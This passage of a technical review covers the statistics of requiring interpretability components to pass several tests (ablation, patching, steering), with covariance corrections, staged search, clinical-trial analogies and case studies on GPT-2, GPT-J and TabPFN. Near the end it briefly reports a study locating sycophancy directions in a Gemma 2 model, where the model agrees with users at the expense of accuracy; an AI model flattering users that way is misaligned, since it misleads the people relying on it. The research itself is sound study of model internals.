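The lower limit can be zero even when every test finds most of the responsible components. If three tests each miss a different third of them, each test has a sensitivity of 0.67, but the joint sensitivity is zero. Dependence between tests makes little difference when the tests are very sensitive. If all three sensitivities are 0.95, the joint sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95, and it is 0.86 if the tests are independent.

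### Testing in stages

Running every test on every component takes a lot of compute, so researchers often start with a test that takes little and run the next one only on the components that passed. If each stage uses a fixed threshold and drops only the components that fail, this is still the all-must-pass rule, because a component survives exactly when it clears every threshold, in whatever order the tests are run. But the later tests have no results for the components already dropped, which biases any sensitivities estimated from those tests.

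Object-detection software has long used this design. To find faces in a photograph, a program runs a series of classifiers on each patch of the image and stops at the first rejection. Lefakis and Fleuret (2010), in *Joint Cascade Optimization Using a Product of Boosted Classifiers*, call this a "lazy evaluation of the conjunction". They compared their own method with a standard ten-stage detector in which each stage had a threshold low enough to let through 99.5% of the true targets. If that rate applies to the targets that reach each stage, 95% pass all ten (0.995¹⁰, by the chain rule), and the detector can use that many stages only because each one misses so few.

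The order of the stages does affect the cost. Let test A cost c_A per component and reject a share q_A of the components it receives, and define c_B and q_B in the same way for test B. If the results are independent across all the components tested, the expected cost per component is

$$\text{A first: } c_A+(1-q_A)\,c_B \qquad\qquad \text{B first: } c_B+(1-q_B)\,c_A$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that A should go first when c_A/q_A is smaller than c_B/q_B. The same comparison applies to any two neighbouring tests in a longer series, so the order with the lowest cost runs the tests in increasing order of cost divided by rejection rate. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews this result and its many extensions.

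For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, assume the following costs and rejection rates:

| Test | Minutes per head | Share rejected | Minutes ÷ share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Patching | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Steering | 10 | 0.8 | 12.5 |

In this order, the expected time per head is 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.4 minutes, or just under six hours for the whole model. The reverse order takes 10.5 minutes per head, or about 25 hours. About three heads pass every test in either order.

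In a real network the results will not be independent across all components, because a useless component tends to fail every test. This makes it much harder to find the test order that takes the least computing time on average. Ünlüyurt reports that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, although one method guarantees an average time of at most four times the minimum. A poor order wastes computing time but does not change which components pass.

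That guarantee disappears when a stage keeps a fixed number of components instead of applying a fixed threshold. Imagine three heads with these effects:

| Head | Ablation effect | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 5 |

A researcher who keeps the top two components on ablation and then the top one on patching ends up with B. Running the patching stage first leaves only C, which then passes the ablation stage because no other components remain. A component's rank depends on which others are still in the pool, so the order of the stages now affects which component is kept.

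### A staged search for the heads that retrieve network information

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, used a four-step search with cuts of both kinds to find the heads responsible for retrieving information from a prompt. They gave five language models a short record containing a website's domain name and its IP address, the number that identifies it on the internet, and asked for one or the other. The models only had to find the right item in the prompt and copy it.

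1. They ablated each candidate head by setting its output to zero, measured how far the log-probability of the answer's first token fell, and kept the 50 heads with the largest effects.
2. They tested those 50 heads by noising and denoising, with the retrieval prompt as the clean one. The corrupted prompt contained the same record but asked for the website's category.
3. They dropped any head whose ablation hurt retrieval no more than it hurt three control tasks on average. From the rest, they kept the 20 with the largest *sum* of noising and denoising effects.
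4. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each head's activity, and discarded heads whose probe often mistook a prompt that merely mentioned network vocabulary for a retrieval prompt.

Between one and nine heads remained in each model. The last two columns of the table show how much the answer's log-probability changed when Kadir and colleagues patched all of a model's remaining heads at once.

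| Model | Candidate heads | Share kept by the ablation screen | Heads left at the end | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 128 | 39% | 9 | 0.103 | 9.35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 128 | 39% | 4 | 0.020 | 2.04 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 224 | 22% | 2 | 0.000 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 280 | 18% | 5 | 0.000 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 4% | 1 | 0.000 | 1.22 |

We can't calculate the search's joint sensitivity from these numbers without knowing how many heads were responsible. If one head of 1,152 remains, the search missed nothing if that head was the only responsible one, but missed at least 19 if 20 were responsible. The ablation screen was also stricter in some models than in others. The 50 heads it kept were 39% of the candidates in two models and only 4% in another.

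Kadir and colleagues trained a detector on the selected heads' activity to recognise when a model was retrieving network information. With all 20 heads from step 3, the detector raised a false alarm on every prompt that asked for an address without supplying a record. Using only the heads that passed step 4, the last step, removed these false alarms in the three Qwen models but not in the two Gemma models.

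Step 3 adds the two patching effects instead of requiring a head to pass both tests. A head with a noising effect of 0 and a denoising effect of 2 therefore ranks above a head that scores 0.9 on both, although a threshold of 0.5 on each would accept only the second. The choice mattered here because noising had almost no measurable effect. If each effect had to reach 0.1, the final sets of heads would pass the denoising test in all five models but would pass both tests only in Qwen3.5-4B.

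Kadir and colleagues attribute the small noising effects to answers that were already close to certain. In two of the models, the right token had a log-probability of about −0.0001 (a probability of 99.99%). Cutting that token's lead over the alternatives by a full logit would change its log-probability by less than 0.0002. A noising test scored this way would have a sensitivity near zero, and so would any rule that requires passing it, however good the other tests were. The initial ablation screen used the same score, so its ranking in these models may also rest on very small differences. They ran the search only once per model and did not measure how much the ranking would vary.

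Lefakis and Fleuret propose another way to soften a strict rule, so that a candidate can narrowly fail one stage and still be accepted. Their detector treats each stage's response as a probability, multiplies the probabilities and compares the product with a single threshold. A candidate with responses of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.45 has a product of 0.41, while one with three responses of 0.6 has a product of 0.22. A strict rule with a threshold of 0.5 at every stage would accept only the second candidate, while a threshold of 0.3 on the product would accept only the first. The method clearly outperformed the standard detector at finding pedestrians and did about as well or slightly better on faces. A product is stricter than Kadir and colleagues' sum, because a response of zero at any stage still rejects the candidate.

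To check their selection, Kadir and colleagues ran a second search that ablated heads together. It began with the most damaging head, then repeatedly added the head that did the most further damage when ablated along with those already chosen. It stopped after ten heads, or once the next head added less than 5% of the first one's damage. This method can find a head that seems unimportant when ablated alone because another head does the same job. Only three to five of the heads it chose were among the 20 from step 3 (a Jaccard index of 0.12 to 0.20), and Kadir and colleagues describe the two sets as equally damaging to remove.

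When the second search ran to its limit of ten heads, it must have chosen at least five that were missing from the list of 20. It chose only from the top 30 heads in the original ablation ranking, so the missing heads had all passed the ablation screen and step 3 had dropped them. Some may be responsible heads that step 3 dropped wrongly. Others may be heads that many tasks need, which the selectivity requirement correctly removed but the second search could still choose because it had no such requirement. The second search also could not recover a head that ranked below 30th because a backup covered for it, so the comparison cannot be used to estimate how many responsible heads the ablation screen missed.

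## How does dependence between the tests change the answer?

Multiplying the tests' sensitivities gives the correct combined sensitivity only if passes are independent among the responsible components. Independence is rarely a safe assumption, because two tests of the same component often share prompts and a score, and a component with a large effect is more likely to pass both. For two tests, the product can be corrected with one additional number.

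### The correction for two tests

Let A equal 1 if a responsible component passes ablation and 0 if it fails, and define B in the same way for steering. The product AB equals 1 only for a component that passes both tests, so the joint sensitivity is the average of AB. The *covariance* of A and B is that average minus the product of the two separate averages, which gives

$$\text{joint sensitivity} = s_A\, s_B + \operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

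In the earlier example, 14 of 20 responsible components passed ablation and 12 passed steering. The number that pass both can be anything from 6 to 12.

| Pass both tests | Joint sensitivity | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| 8.4 (average if independent) | 0.42 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.30 | −0.12 |

When the covariance is positive, the tests tend to miss the same components, so the rule loses fewer in total than the product predicts. A negative covariance has the opposite effect, because the tests tend to miss different components.

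Dependence matters little if one test is much weaker than the other. The covariance can't exceed the weaker test's sensitivity multiplied by the stronger test's miss rate, so it is small if either of those is small. *Simultaneous inference of correlated marginal tests using intersection-union or union-intersection test principle* (2021) includes simulated drug trials with 15% power on one outcome and about 75% on the other. The chance of succeeding on both was 15% when the correlation between the outcomes was 0.9, and 13% when it was 0.09.

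With three tests, knowing the covariance of every pair is no longer enough to determine the joint sensitivity. For example, 20 responsible components might fall into four groups of five, where one group passes only ablation, one only patching, one only steering, and one all three. Ten components then pass each test and five pass each pair of tests, as independence predicts, but the joint sensitivity is 0.25 instead of the 0.125 that independence would give. If instead one group fails every test and each of the other three passes a different pair, the counts for single tests and pairs stay the same, but the joint sensitivity is zero.

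### Two sources of covariance

Write p_A(c) and p_B(c) for component c's power in each test. A standard identity, the law of total covariance, splits the covariance into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(A,B) = \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_c\big[\operatorname{Cov}(A,B \mid c)\big]}_{\text{shared measurement}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_c\big(p_A(c),\,p_B(c)\big)}_{\text{differences between components}}$$

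The shared-measurement part of the dependence is how much one component's results on the two tests would rise and fall together if the researcher repeated both tests on new samples. It is zero if each test uses its own fresh prompts. The other part is the tendency of components with high power in one test to have high power in the other, and fresh prompts do not remove it.

Suppose half of the responsible components have a power of 0.95 in both tests and the other half have 0.35 in both, so each test has a sensitivity of 0.65. The easy half passes both tests with probability 0.90 and the hard half with probability 0.12, so the joint sensitivity is 0.51, compared with 0.42 if the tests were independent. If the components that are easy to detect by ablation were hard to detect by steering, and vice versa, the joint sensitivity would be 0.33.

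With enough prompts, chance hardly affects the verdicts, so the shared-measurement part shrinks towards zero, but the overlap between the two tests' structural misses remains.

### Tests that share prompts, scores or judges

An unusual prompt can raise a head's measured effect in both ablation and patching. If both tests average over the same prompts, the two averages are as correlated as the two effects on a single prompt, however many prompts there are. Offen and colleagues make the equivalent point about trials, where the correlation between outcomes measured on the same patients carries over to the test statistics. Using the same language model to grade the answers in both tests can add another shared error.

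Using the same prompts across tests could also push their results in opposite directions. In the network-retrieval study by Kadir and colleagues, the answers were nearly certain, so noising had almost no measurable effect, while the corrupted runs left a lot of room for denoising to restore performance.

The usual model for shared errors treats the test results as *correlated normal scores*. Each score Zⱼ varies from sample to sample along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each pair of scores has a correlation ρ. The component passes if every score clears its threshold zⱼ:

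$$\text{joint power} = P(Z_1 > z_1,\; Z_2 > z_2,\; \dots,\; Z_k > z_k)$$

If ρ is 0, this is the product of the powers. If ρ is 1 and the powers are equal, it is the power of a single test. Kolampally and Kohl (2017), in *Sample Size Calculation for Clinical Trials with Multiple Primary Endpoints*, apply the formula to drug trials with *co-primary endpoints*, which means that the drug must succeed on every main outcome. Offen and colleagues calculated the joint power when each outcome has a power of 80%:

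| Correlation | 2 outcomes | 3 outcomes | 4 outcomes | 9 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 51% | 41% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 55% | 47% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 61% | 56% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 73% | 69% | 66% | 58% |

Weak correlation adds little power when there are few tests. With three outcomes, a correlation of 0.2 raises the joint power by only four points, and a correlation of 0.8 still leaves it 11 points below the power of a single test. The benefit is much larger with nine outcomes, because the joint power would be only 13% (0.8⁹) if they were independent.

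The same pattern appears in the number of patients a trial needs. Kolampally and Kohl use the effects from a trial of the Alzheimer's drug donepezil, which measured cognition on one scale and doctors' overall impressions on another. A joint power of 80% requires 92 patients per group if the outcomes are independent, 90 at a correlation of 0.3, 87 at 0.5 and 82 at 0.8. The outcome with the smaller effect would need 72 patients per group on its own, so a correlation of 0.8 removes only about half of the 20 extra patients per group needed when the outcomes are independent.

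Offen and colleagues found that a trial with three outcomes of equal effect needs 49% more patients than a trial with one outcome if the three are uncorrelated, and 27% more if their correlation is 0.8. The increase is larger for interpretability tests that compare an effect with a fixed minimum. Each of three such tests needs about three times as many prompts as a single test if they are independent (a power of about 0.93), and about twice as many if their correlation is 0.8 (a power of about 0.88).

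A shared score can also make every test fail at once. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, studied why code-writing models tend to choose Python. Their score compared the probabilities of words that open Python code with the probabilities of words that open code in another language, the target. The score differed by about 1.6 between Python and target-language prompts when the prompts were built to force a choice of language, but by only about 0.01 on ordinary code, where the model was not about to write any of those words. In all ten settings with ordinary code, the search found no circuit that beat random controls, and neither patching nor steering succeeded. Pooling such results with those from prompts that force a choice would make the tests look dependent, even if their results were unrelated within each set of prompts.

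### Components that are easy or hard to detect

Now suppose that every test uses fresh prompts, so the tests share no errors, but some components are easier to detect than others. Each responsible component has its own pass rate p, which is the same in every test. It passes all k tests with probability pᵏ, and the joint sensitivity is the average of pᵏ over the responsible components.

The *beta distribution* is a convenient way to describe how p varies. It covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. The average pass rate is a/(a + b), and the correlation between passes in any two tests is 1/(a + b + 1). The joint sensitivity is then

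$$\frac{a}{a+b}\times\frac{a+1}{a+b+1}\times\dots\times\frac{a+k-1}{a+b+k-1}$$

An average pass rate of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.2 require a = 3.2 and b = 0.8.

| Number of tests | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint sensitivity if independent | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Joint sensitivity in the beta model | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Pass rate on the last test, among components that passed the others (beta model) | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

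The bottom row shows why the decline slows. Components with low pass rates tend to fail early, so the ones that reach a later test are easier to detect than average. With independent passes, each test removes a fifth of the remaining components, whereas in the beta model the tenth test removes only 6% of those remaining.

The accepted set therefore contains mostly the components that pass most easily. In this example, 38% of responsible components have a pass rate above 0.9, but they make up 82% of those that pass ten tests. Components with a pass rate below 0.5 are 8% of the total and less than 1% of those that pass three tests. In a real network, the easy components are likely to be those with large effects and no backups. The hard ones are likely to include components whose effects are small or masked by self-repair, or that share their function with others. A researcher who kept only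 the components that passed would probably conclude that the behaviour depends on a few strong components.

The ten-test figure depends heavily on the shape of the beta distribution. Suppose instead that 5% of the components never pass and the rest all have a pass rate of 0.84. The average is still 0.8 and the correlation still 0.2, but the joint sensitivity for ten tests is 0.17. If 44% always pass and the rest have a pass rate of 0.64, the average and correlation are the same, but the joint sensitivity for ten tests is 0.45. For three tests, the two cases give 0.56 and 0.59, both close to the beta model's 0.58. A correlation measured on pairs of tests therefore predicts joint sensitivity reasonably well for three tests but poorly for ten.

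The model also assumes that a component is equally easy to detect by every method, which is doubtful for tests as different as ablation and steering. A head with a strong backup may be hard to detect by ablation but easy to detect by steering. If many components are like that, the covariance can be zero or negative, and the joint sensitivity falls to or below the value it would have if the tests were independent.

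### Why overlap is not a free remedy

Running the same test twice on the same prompts is the simplest way to stop misses from compounding. Every component that passes once passes again, so the second run doesn't reduce sensitivity, but it also provides no new information.

In *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases*, Dickson, Durrant and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in simulated drug trials with two outcomes. Each outcome had a 5% chance of showing a benefit when there was none. The last column below is the chance that an effective drug passes divided by the chance that a useless one does.

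| Requirement | Effective drug passes | Useless drug passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome | 87% | 5% | 17 |
| Both outcomes, correlation 0.9 | 83% | 3% | about 28 |
| Both outcomes, correlation 0.4 | 77% | 0.7% | 110 |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.9 increased power by six points but made a false pass about four times as likely. A pass on two strongly correlated outcomes is only slightly better evidence than a pass on one. Offen and colleagues argue that outcomes with a correlation above 0.9 probably measure the same thing, so a trial should be allowed to use one of them or combine them into a single score.

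However, a second test can still be useful when errors are correlated, if the two tests respond to different things. Dickson and colleagues also simulated a drug that improved only one of the outcomes, and it passed on both in 5% of trials, even at a correlation of 0.9. Similarly, if a direction can steer the model but the network never uses it, a good ablation test should reject it, even if both tests use the same prompts.

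Dependence between the tests preserves sensitivity when their results are correlated across responsible components, but it weakens the evidence when their results are correlated across the others. In these trials a single correlation governed both, because it came from the patients. In a network the two correlations can differ. If responsible components vary in the size of their effects, each will tend to pass or fail all the tests, but that gives an irrelevant component no reason to pass them all. But scoring the same zero-ablation by logit difference and then by log-probability could accept the same false component twice, such as the constant-output head described earlier. The best pair of tests would give the same result for each responsible component and make unrelated errors about the rest.

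### What is known about agreement between real tests

The best-known evidence that two methods can disagree comes from editing facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that the language model GPT-J had learned, such as where a university is located. They used *causal tracing* to measure where each fact appeared to be stored. This is a form of denoising in which the corrupted run has random noise added to the subject's name. They also tried to overwrite each fact by changing the weights of one layer at a time. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

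Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to state them despite a noisy prompt. Across these variants and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They conclude that tracing shows where the network carries a fact, not where an edit can best override it.

This result is less informative about an all-must-pass rule than it may seem. At layer 6, the edits achieved 99% of the possible improvement on average, so at most about 2% of them could have achieved less than half. A test that nearly everything passes has almost no covariance with any other test, and requiring it would hardly change which components the rule accepts.

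Later work explains the gap in several ways. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that tracing and a related patching method tend to pick out the components that extract a fact for the output rather than the earlier ones that look it up, which makes edits less robust. Wang and Veitch found that optimised edits often worked as well at random heads as at the heads that localisation had identified, and they argue that a successful edit is little or no evidence of where a behaviour is located.

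Steering can also fail where localisation succeeds. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studied errors in which a model writes a plus for a minus, or the reverse, in the middle of a calculation. It tested five models on two kinds of mathematics problem. In every combination of model and problem type, 70% to 100% of the wrong signs became most strongly favoured in the last quarter of the network. Steering against the wrong sign corrected from 4% to 93% of the errors. Steering worked on 13 of 14 held-out errors in one Llama model but on almost none in Phi-4, although Phi-4's decisions were located just as consistently. In Phi-4, about 15 layers contributed to the sign, and the wrong sign led by a median of 17.8 logits. Localisation succeeded almost everywhere, so it could not be used to predict where steering would fail.

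Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave two scores to 100 random sparse autoencoder latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. A latent's input score is high if the words that activate it are also the words its weights promote. Its output score is high if amplifying it makes those promoted words more likely. Few latents scored high on both, as high input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones.

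One latent in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" and an output score near zero, and steering with it had no useful effect. Selecting latents by output score made steering two to three times as effective. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour are not the best for steering it. A rule requiring both scores to be high would therefore reject nearly all latents, including those that detect a concept early on and those that write it later. But the input score involves no intervention, and many of the random latents may have had nothing to do with any particular behaviour.

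The clearest comparison of ablation and patching comes from TabPFN-2.5, a model that makes predictions from tables of numbers. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested the three heads that combine information across columns in each of its 18 layers. When the task was to compute a × b + c, ablating head 2 had the largest effect in layer 0, about five times that of any other head in any layer, but patching it had the largest effect in layer 6. For heads 0 and 1, both tests had the largest effect in the same layer, 13 and 12 respectively.

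Heads with the same number in different layers have separate weights, so head 2 in layer 0 and head 2 in layer 6 are different components. Under a strict ablation threshold, only the one in layer 0 could pass, and the one in layer 6 would fail despite its large patching effect. On a second task with 50 input columns, head 1 had its largest ablation and patching effects in the same layer, but patching it moved the prediction in the wrong direction. Gupta and colleagues also tried steering, but no direction improved predictions on new samples at any site they tested, so no component would have passed a rule that required steering. The study covers only two artificial datasets.

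Other results suggest that tests agree when the cases differ greatly in difficulty. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, steered six models on 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, using directions computed from worked examples. Patching at the right layer fully restored the correct behaviour on tasks where steering worked well, but patching restored nothing at any layer on the hardest tasks. Easy cases passed every test and hard cases failed every test, but this pattern holds between tasks, not between components within a task.

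Nadaf found less agreement between steering and decoding (reading the answer from the network's intermediate activity). In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the model's own output layer could not decode the answer from earlier layers. In three others, the answer was decodable but steering failed. A small trained classifier recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, so some of the disagreement came from a weak decoder.

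Kumar and colleagues provide one of the few counts of how often both tests pass. In the 45 settings with prompts that forced a choice of language, patching succeeded in two and steering in nine, including both where patching succeeded. If the results were independent, we would expect both tests to succeed in 0.4 settings on average. Two joint passes are too few to estimate a correlation, and the settings are not separate cases, because 15 of them repeat the same models and languages with more components. We also don't know which settings contained a small set of responsible components for the tests to find, so some of the agreement may come from settings with nothing to detect.

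None of these studies measures the correlation between passes among components known to be responsible, which the covariance formula requires. They compare facts, tasks, randomly chosen latents, or heads whose true roles are unknown. Using one of the tests to decide which components are responsible would be circular, because that test would then have no misses by definition. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that remove knowledge from language models, avoids this circularity by fixing where the knowledge will be stored before the model sees the data. Estimating the covariance would require a similar network with many components known to be responsible, and running every test on each of them.

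## Can ablation and patching be bound to disagree about the same component?

Some arrangements of components guarantee that either ablation or denoising will miss a component that plays a full part in a behaviour.

### OR, AND and additive arrangements

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with three components. A and B both feed C, and only C connects to the output. In an *OR arrangement*, C works if either A or B carries the right signal, as when two heads do the same job in parallel. In an *AND arrangement*, C needs the right signal from both, as when a later head depends on an earlier one. C could also add up what it receives, in an *additive arrangement*.

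Write 1 for clean activity and 0 for corrupted activity, and let A and B contribute half each in the additive case.

| Run | A | B | C if OR | C if AND | C if additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with A noised | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Corrupted, with A denoised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The effect of noising A is the drop from the clean run, and the effect of denoising A is the rise from the corrupted run. With a threshold of, say, 0.3, the verdicts on A are:

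| Test | OR | AND | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising A | 0, fails | 1, passes | 0.5, passes |
| Denoising A | 1, passes | 0, fails | 0.5, passes |

B gets the same results as A. Ablating A works like noising it here, because either way C loses A's signal. C passes both tests in every arrangement, so a rule that requires a component to pass every test would find C but reject A and B, whether they feed C through an OR or an AND.

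Heimersheim and Nanda's example of an AND is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that needs both words produces "Prize". Noising the head breaks the completion, but denoising the head alone does not restore it, because the corrupted run still has a random word in place of "Peace". Denoising the neuron restores the completion, because its clean activity already reflects both words.

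Real OR arrangements are usually less complete than in the table. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding from the Hydra effect study that backups made up for about 70% of a component's contribution. Ablating a component that contributes 1 logit would then have an effect of about 0.3 logits, which passes a threshold of 0.25 but fails one of 0.36.

An additive component can pass both tests because its contribution does not depend on the other components. If A contributes 1 and B contributes 1.5, noising A lowers the total from 2.5 to 1.5 and denoising A raises it from 0 to 1, a change of 1 either way. An additive component can still fail both tests if its contribution is below the threshold, as all of them would if ten components contributed 10% each and the threshold were 15%.

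### How far the product can mislead

Suppose half of the responsible components are in OR arrangements and half are in AND arrangements. Measurement noise gives each component a 5% chance of passing the test it should fail and a 5% chance of failing the test it should pass. Each test uses fresh prompts, so a component's chance of passing both tests is the product of its chances of passing each one.

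| Components | Pass removal | Pass restoration | Pass both | Pass at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR half | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.9525 |
| AND half | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.9525 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0475 | 0.9525 |

Multiplying the two sensitivities predicts a joint sensitivity of 0.25, more than five times the true figure. At the predicted rate, five of 20 responsible components would pass both tests, but on average only about one would. The true figure minus the predicted one is −0.2025. This is the covariance from the previous section, and it is close to the most negative value possible for two tests with these sensitivities.

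Using more prompts lowers the joint sensitivity. With unlimited prompts, the pass rates become 0 and 1, and the joint sensitivity falls to zero even though each test still has a sensitivity of 0.5.

### A proof that needs no self-repair

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation can disagree even if no component compensates for another. The theorem concerns a network that must process some inputs in one way, A, and others in another way, B. A score decides between them, with a positive score selecting A and a negative score selecting B. The score is a sum of a fixed part and one contribution from each component:

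$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i c_i(x)$$

Take an input $x_A$ that the network processes in way A and an input $x_B$ that it processes in way B. Patching component i from $x_A$ into $x_B$, and ablating it on $x_B$, change the score by different amounts:

$$\text{patching: } c_i(x_A) - c_i(x_B) \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } -c_i(x_B)$$

The effect of patching depends on how much the component's contribution differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablation depends only on how large that contribution is on one of them. Either quantity can be large when the other is small.

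Khemais then constructs cases with two or more components in which patching any one component flips the decision but ablating any one component does not. In an example with three components, each contributes 1 on $x_A$ and −0.5 on $x_B$, and the fixed part is 0.5.

| Intervention on $x_B$ | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 | B |
| Patch one component | 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 | A |
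| Ablate one component | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | B |
| Ablate all three | 0.5 | A |

The tests can also disagree in the opposite way. If a component contributes −2 to the score on both inputs, patching it between them changes nothing, but ablating it raises the score by 2.

The components in this construction contribute additively, and additive components were supposed to pass both tests. These do not, partly because of how Khemais scores the result. If the score records only which decision wins, one component in its $x_A$ state is enough to select A, so the sum behaves like an OR. If the score is the change in s, a patch moves it by 1.5 in either direction, and an ablation moves it by 0.5, which would pass a threshold of 0.4. A finer score can therefore let these components pass both tests, but not those in a true OR arrangement, where removing one has no effect.

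In Khemais's version, ablation edits the network's weights, whereas patching changes the activity in a single run. The two disagree because they replace the component's contribution with different values. Editing weights rather than activity does not cause the disagreement, since Khemais proves that, for a single component, editing the weights gives exactly the same result as making the equivalent change to its activity during the run.

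The theorem assumes that contributions add up, that removing one leaves the rest unchanged, and that the score is a linear function of their sum. Real transformers break the second assumption. The layer of neurons after an attention head takes the head's output as input, so ablating the head changes that layer too. Khemais derives a formula for the resulting error and measures it in 39 ablations across five small networks. The idealised model predicted the network's answer less often when the error was larger (a rank correlation of −0.83). A cutoff that cleanly separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 ablations did not hold for the other 25.

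The networks had learned to look up values in a list, with a marker indicating whether to use the displayed symbol directly or decode it first. In one network, patching the output of a single layer of neurons flipped the answer 85% of the time. Ablating the weights that feed the same place broke 43% of the answers, which is clearly a different amount but still enough to pass most thresholds. The search also found only one place where a patch was sufficient, so the network did not have the redundancy of the construction. The experiment is therefore a better example of the difference between the two formulas than of a component that is bound to fail.

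### The same split in trained language models

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small gives stronger evidence. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two patching tests differ by an *interaction*, which measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network:

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction}$$

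In the truth table above, the interaction is −1 for the OR arrangement, +1 for the AND arrangement and 0 for the additive one. Both effects were measured for all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt.

Denoising one name mover head raised the score by 2.58 logits, but noising it lowered the score by only 0.29. The nine heads that detect the repeated name and track its position showed the reverse pattern. All nine ranked among the top 26 heads by noising, but none had a denoising effect above 0.02, because their signal is useful only when other heads are active too.

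If both effects had to reach 0.36 logits, the threshold used earlier for this task, at least 18 of the circuit's 26 heads would fail: the ten just mentioned, the four inhibition heads, whose denoising effects were at most 0.25, and four backup heads whose noising effects were below 0.29. This count leaves out the two negative name movers.

Using more similar prompts makes the tests agree more, but that is not always an improvement. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, the rankings from noising and denoising had a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.51 for unrelated names. Part of that agreement came from both tests missing the same heads. With the swapped names, noising ranked all four induction heads, which belong to the group of nine, outside the top 26.

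Vaidyanathan and colleagues also caution that AND and OR are too coarse to describe every interaction. Three of the four backups with an OR-like pattern had about the same effect with or without the name movers, so these three were not simply substituting for them.

A similar split appears when the components are directions in activation space. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied sycophancy in a Gemma 2 model, meaning its tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Adding a few directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift towards a flattering style of agreement, 86% for a warm style and 40% for one that avoids conflict. Removing the directions from sycophantic runs had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer. Jain and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, but zeroing a layer is so drastic that a much smaller effect could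 still matter to the behaviour.

### How common is each arrangement?

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the connections in GPT-2 small by running each circuit-finding method once with noising and once with denoising. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER (additive) if both did. A rule that requires connections to pass both tests would therefore keep only the ADDER connections.

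| Method | How it selects connections | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Removes them one after another and keeps those whose removal matters | Nearly equal numbers of all three types |
| EAP | Estimates each connection's effect from gradients | Far fewer OR connections |
| EdgePruning | Learns which connections to keep | Few OR and few AND connections, many more ADDER |

These proportions do not show how common each arrangement is in the network. Methods that rank connections by their individual effects undervalue those that work together. If two AND connections jointly contribute 0.8, each is scored at only 0.4 and may fall below the cutoff. The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If noising selects 100 connections and denoising selects 60, at least 40 will count as AND whatever their true type. Chen and colleagues made the circuits equal in size to limit this problem.

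They then checked the labels by removing connections into the same component. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR connection did little. For ADDER connections, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The labels also fit the heads' functions, since AND connections usually came from heads with different functions and OR connections came almost entirely from heads with the same function.

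With ACDC's nearly equal proportions, the all-must-pass rule would lose about two-thirds of the connections. Using the earlier pass rates, and 0.95 in both tests for additive components, each test would have a sensitivity of 0.65. Multiplying the two sensitivities would give a joint sensitivity of 0.42, but the true figure would be 0.33, and about 90% of the accepted components would be additive. The loss would be smaller if measured by contribution to the output, since Chen and colleagues found that ADDER connections contributed the most.

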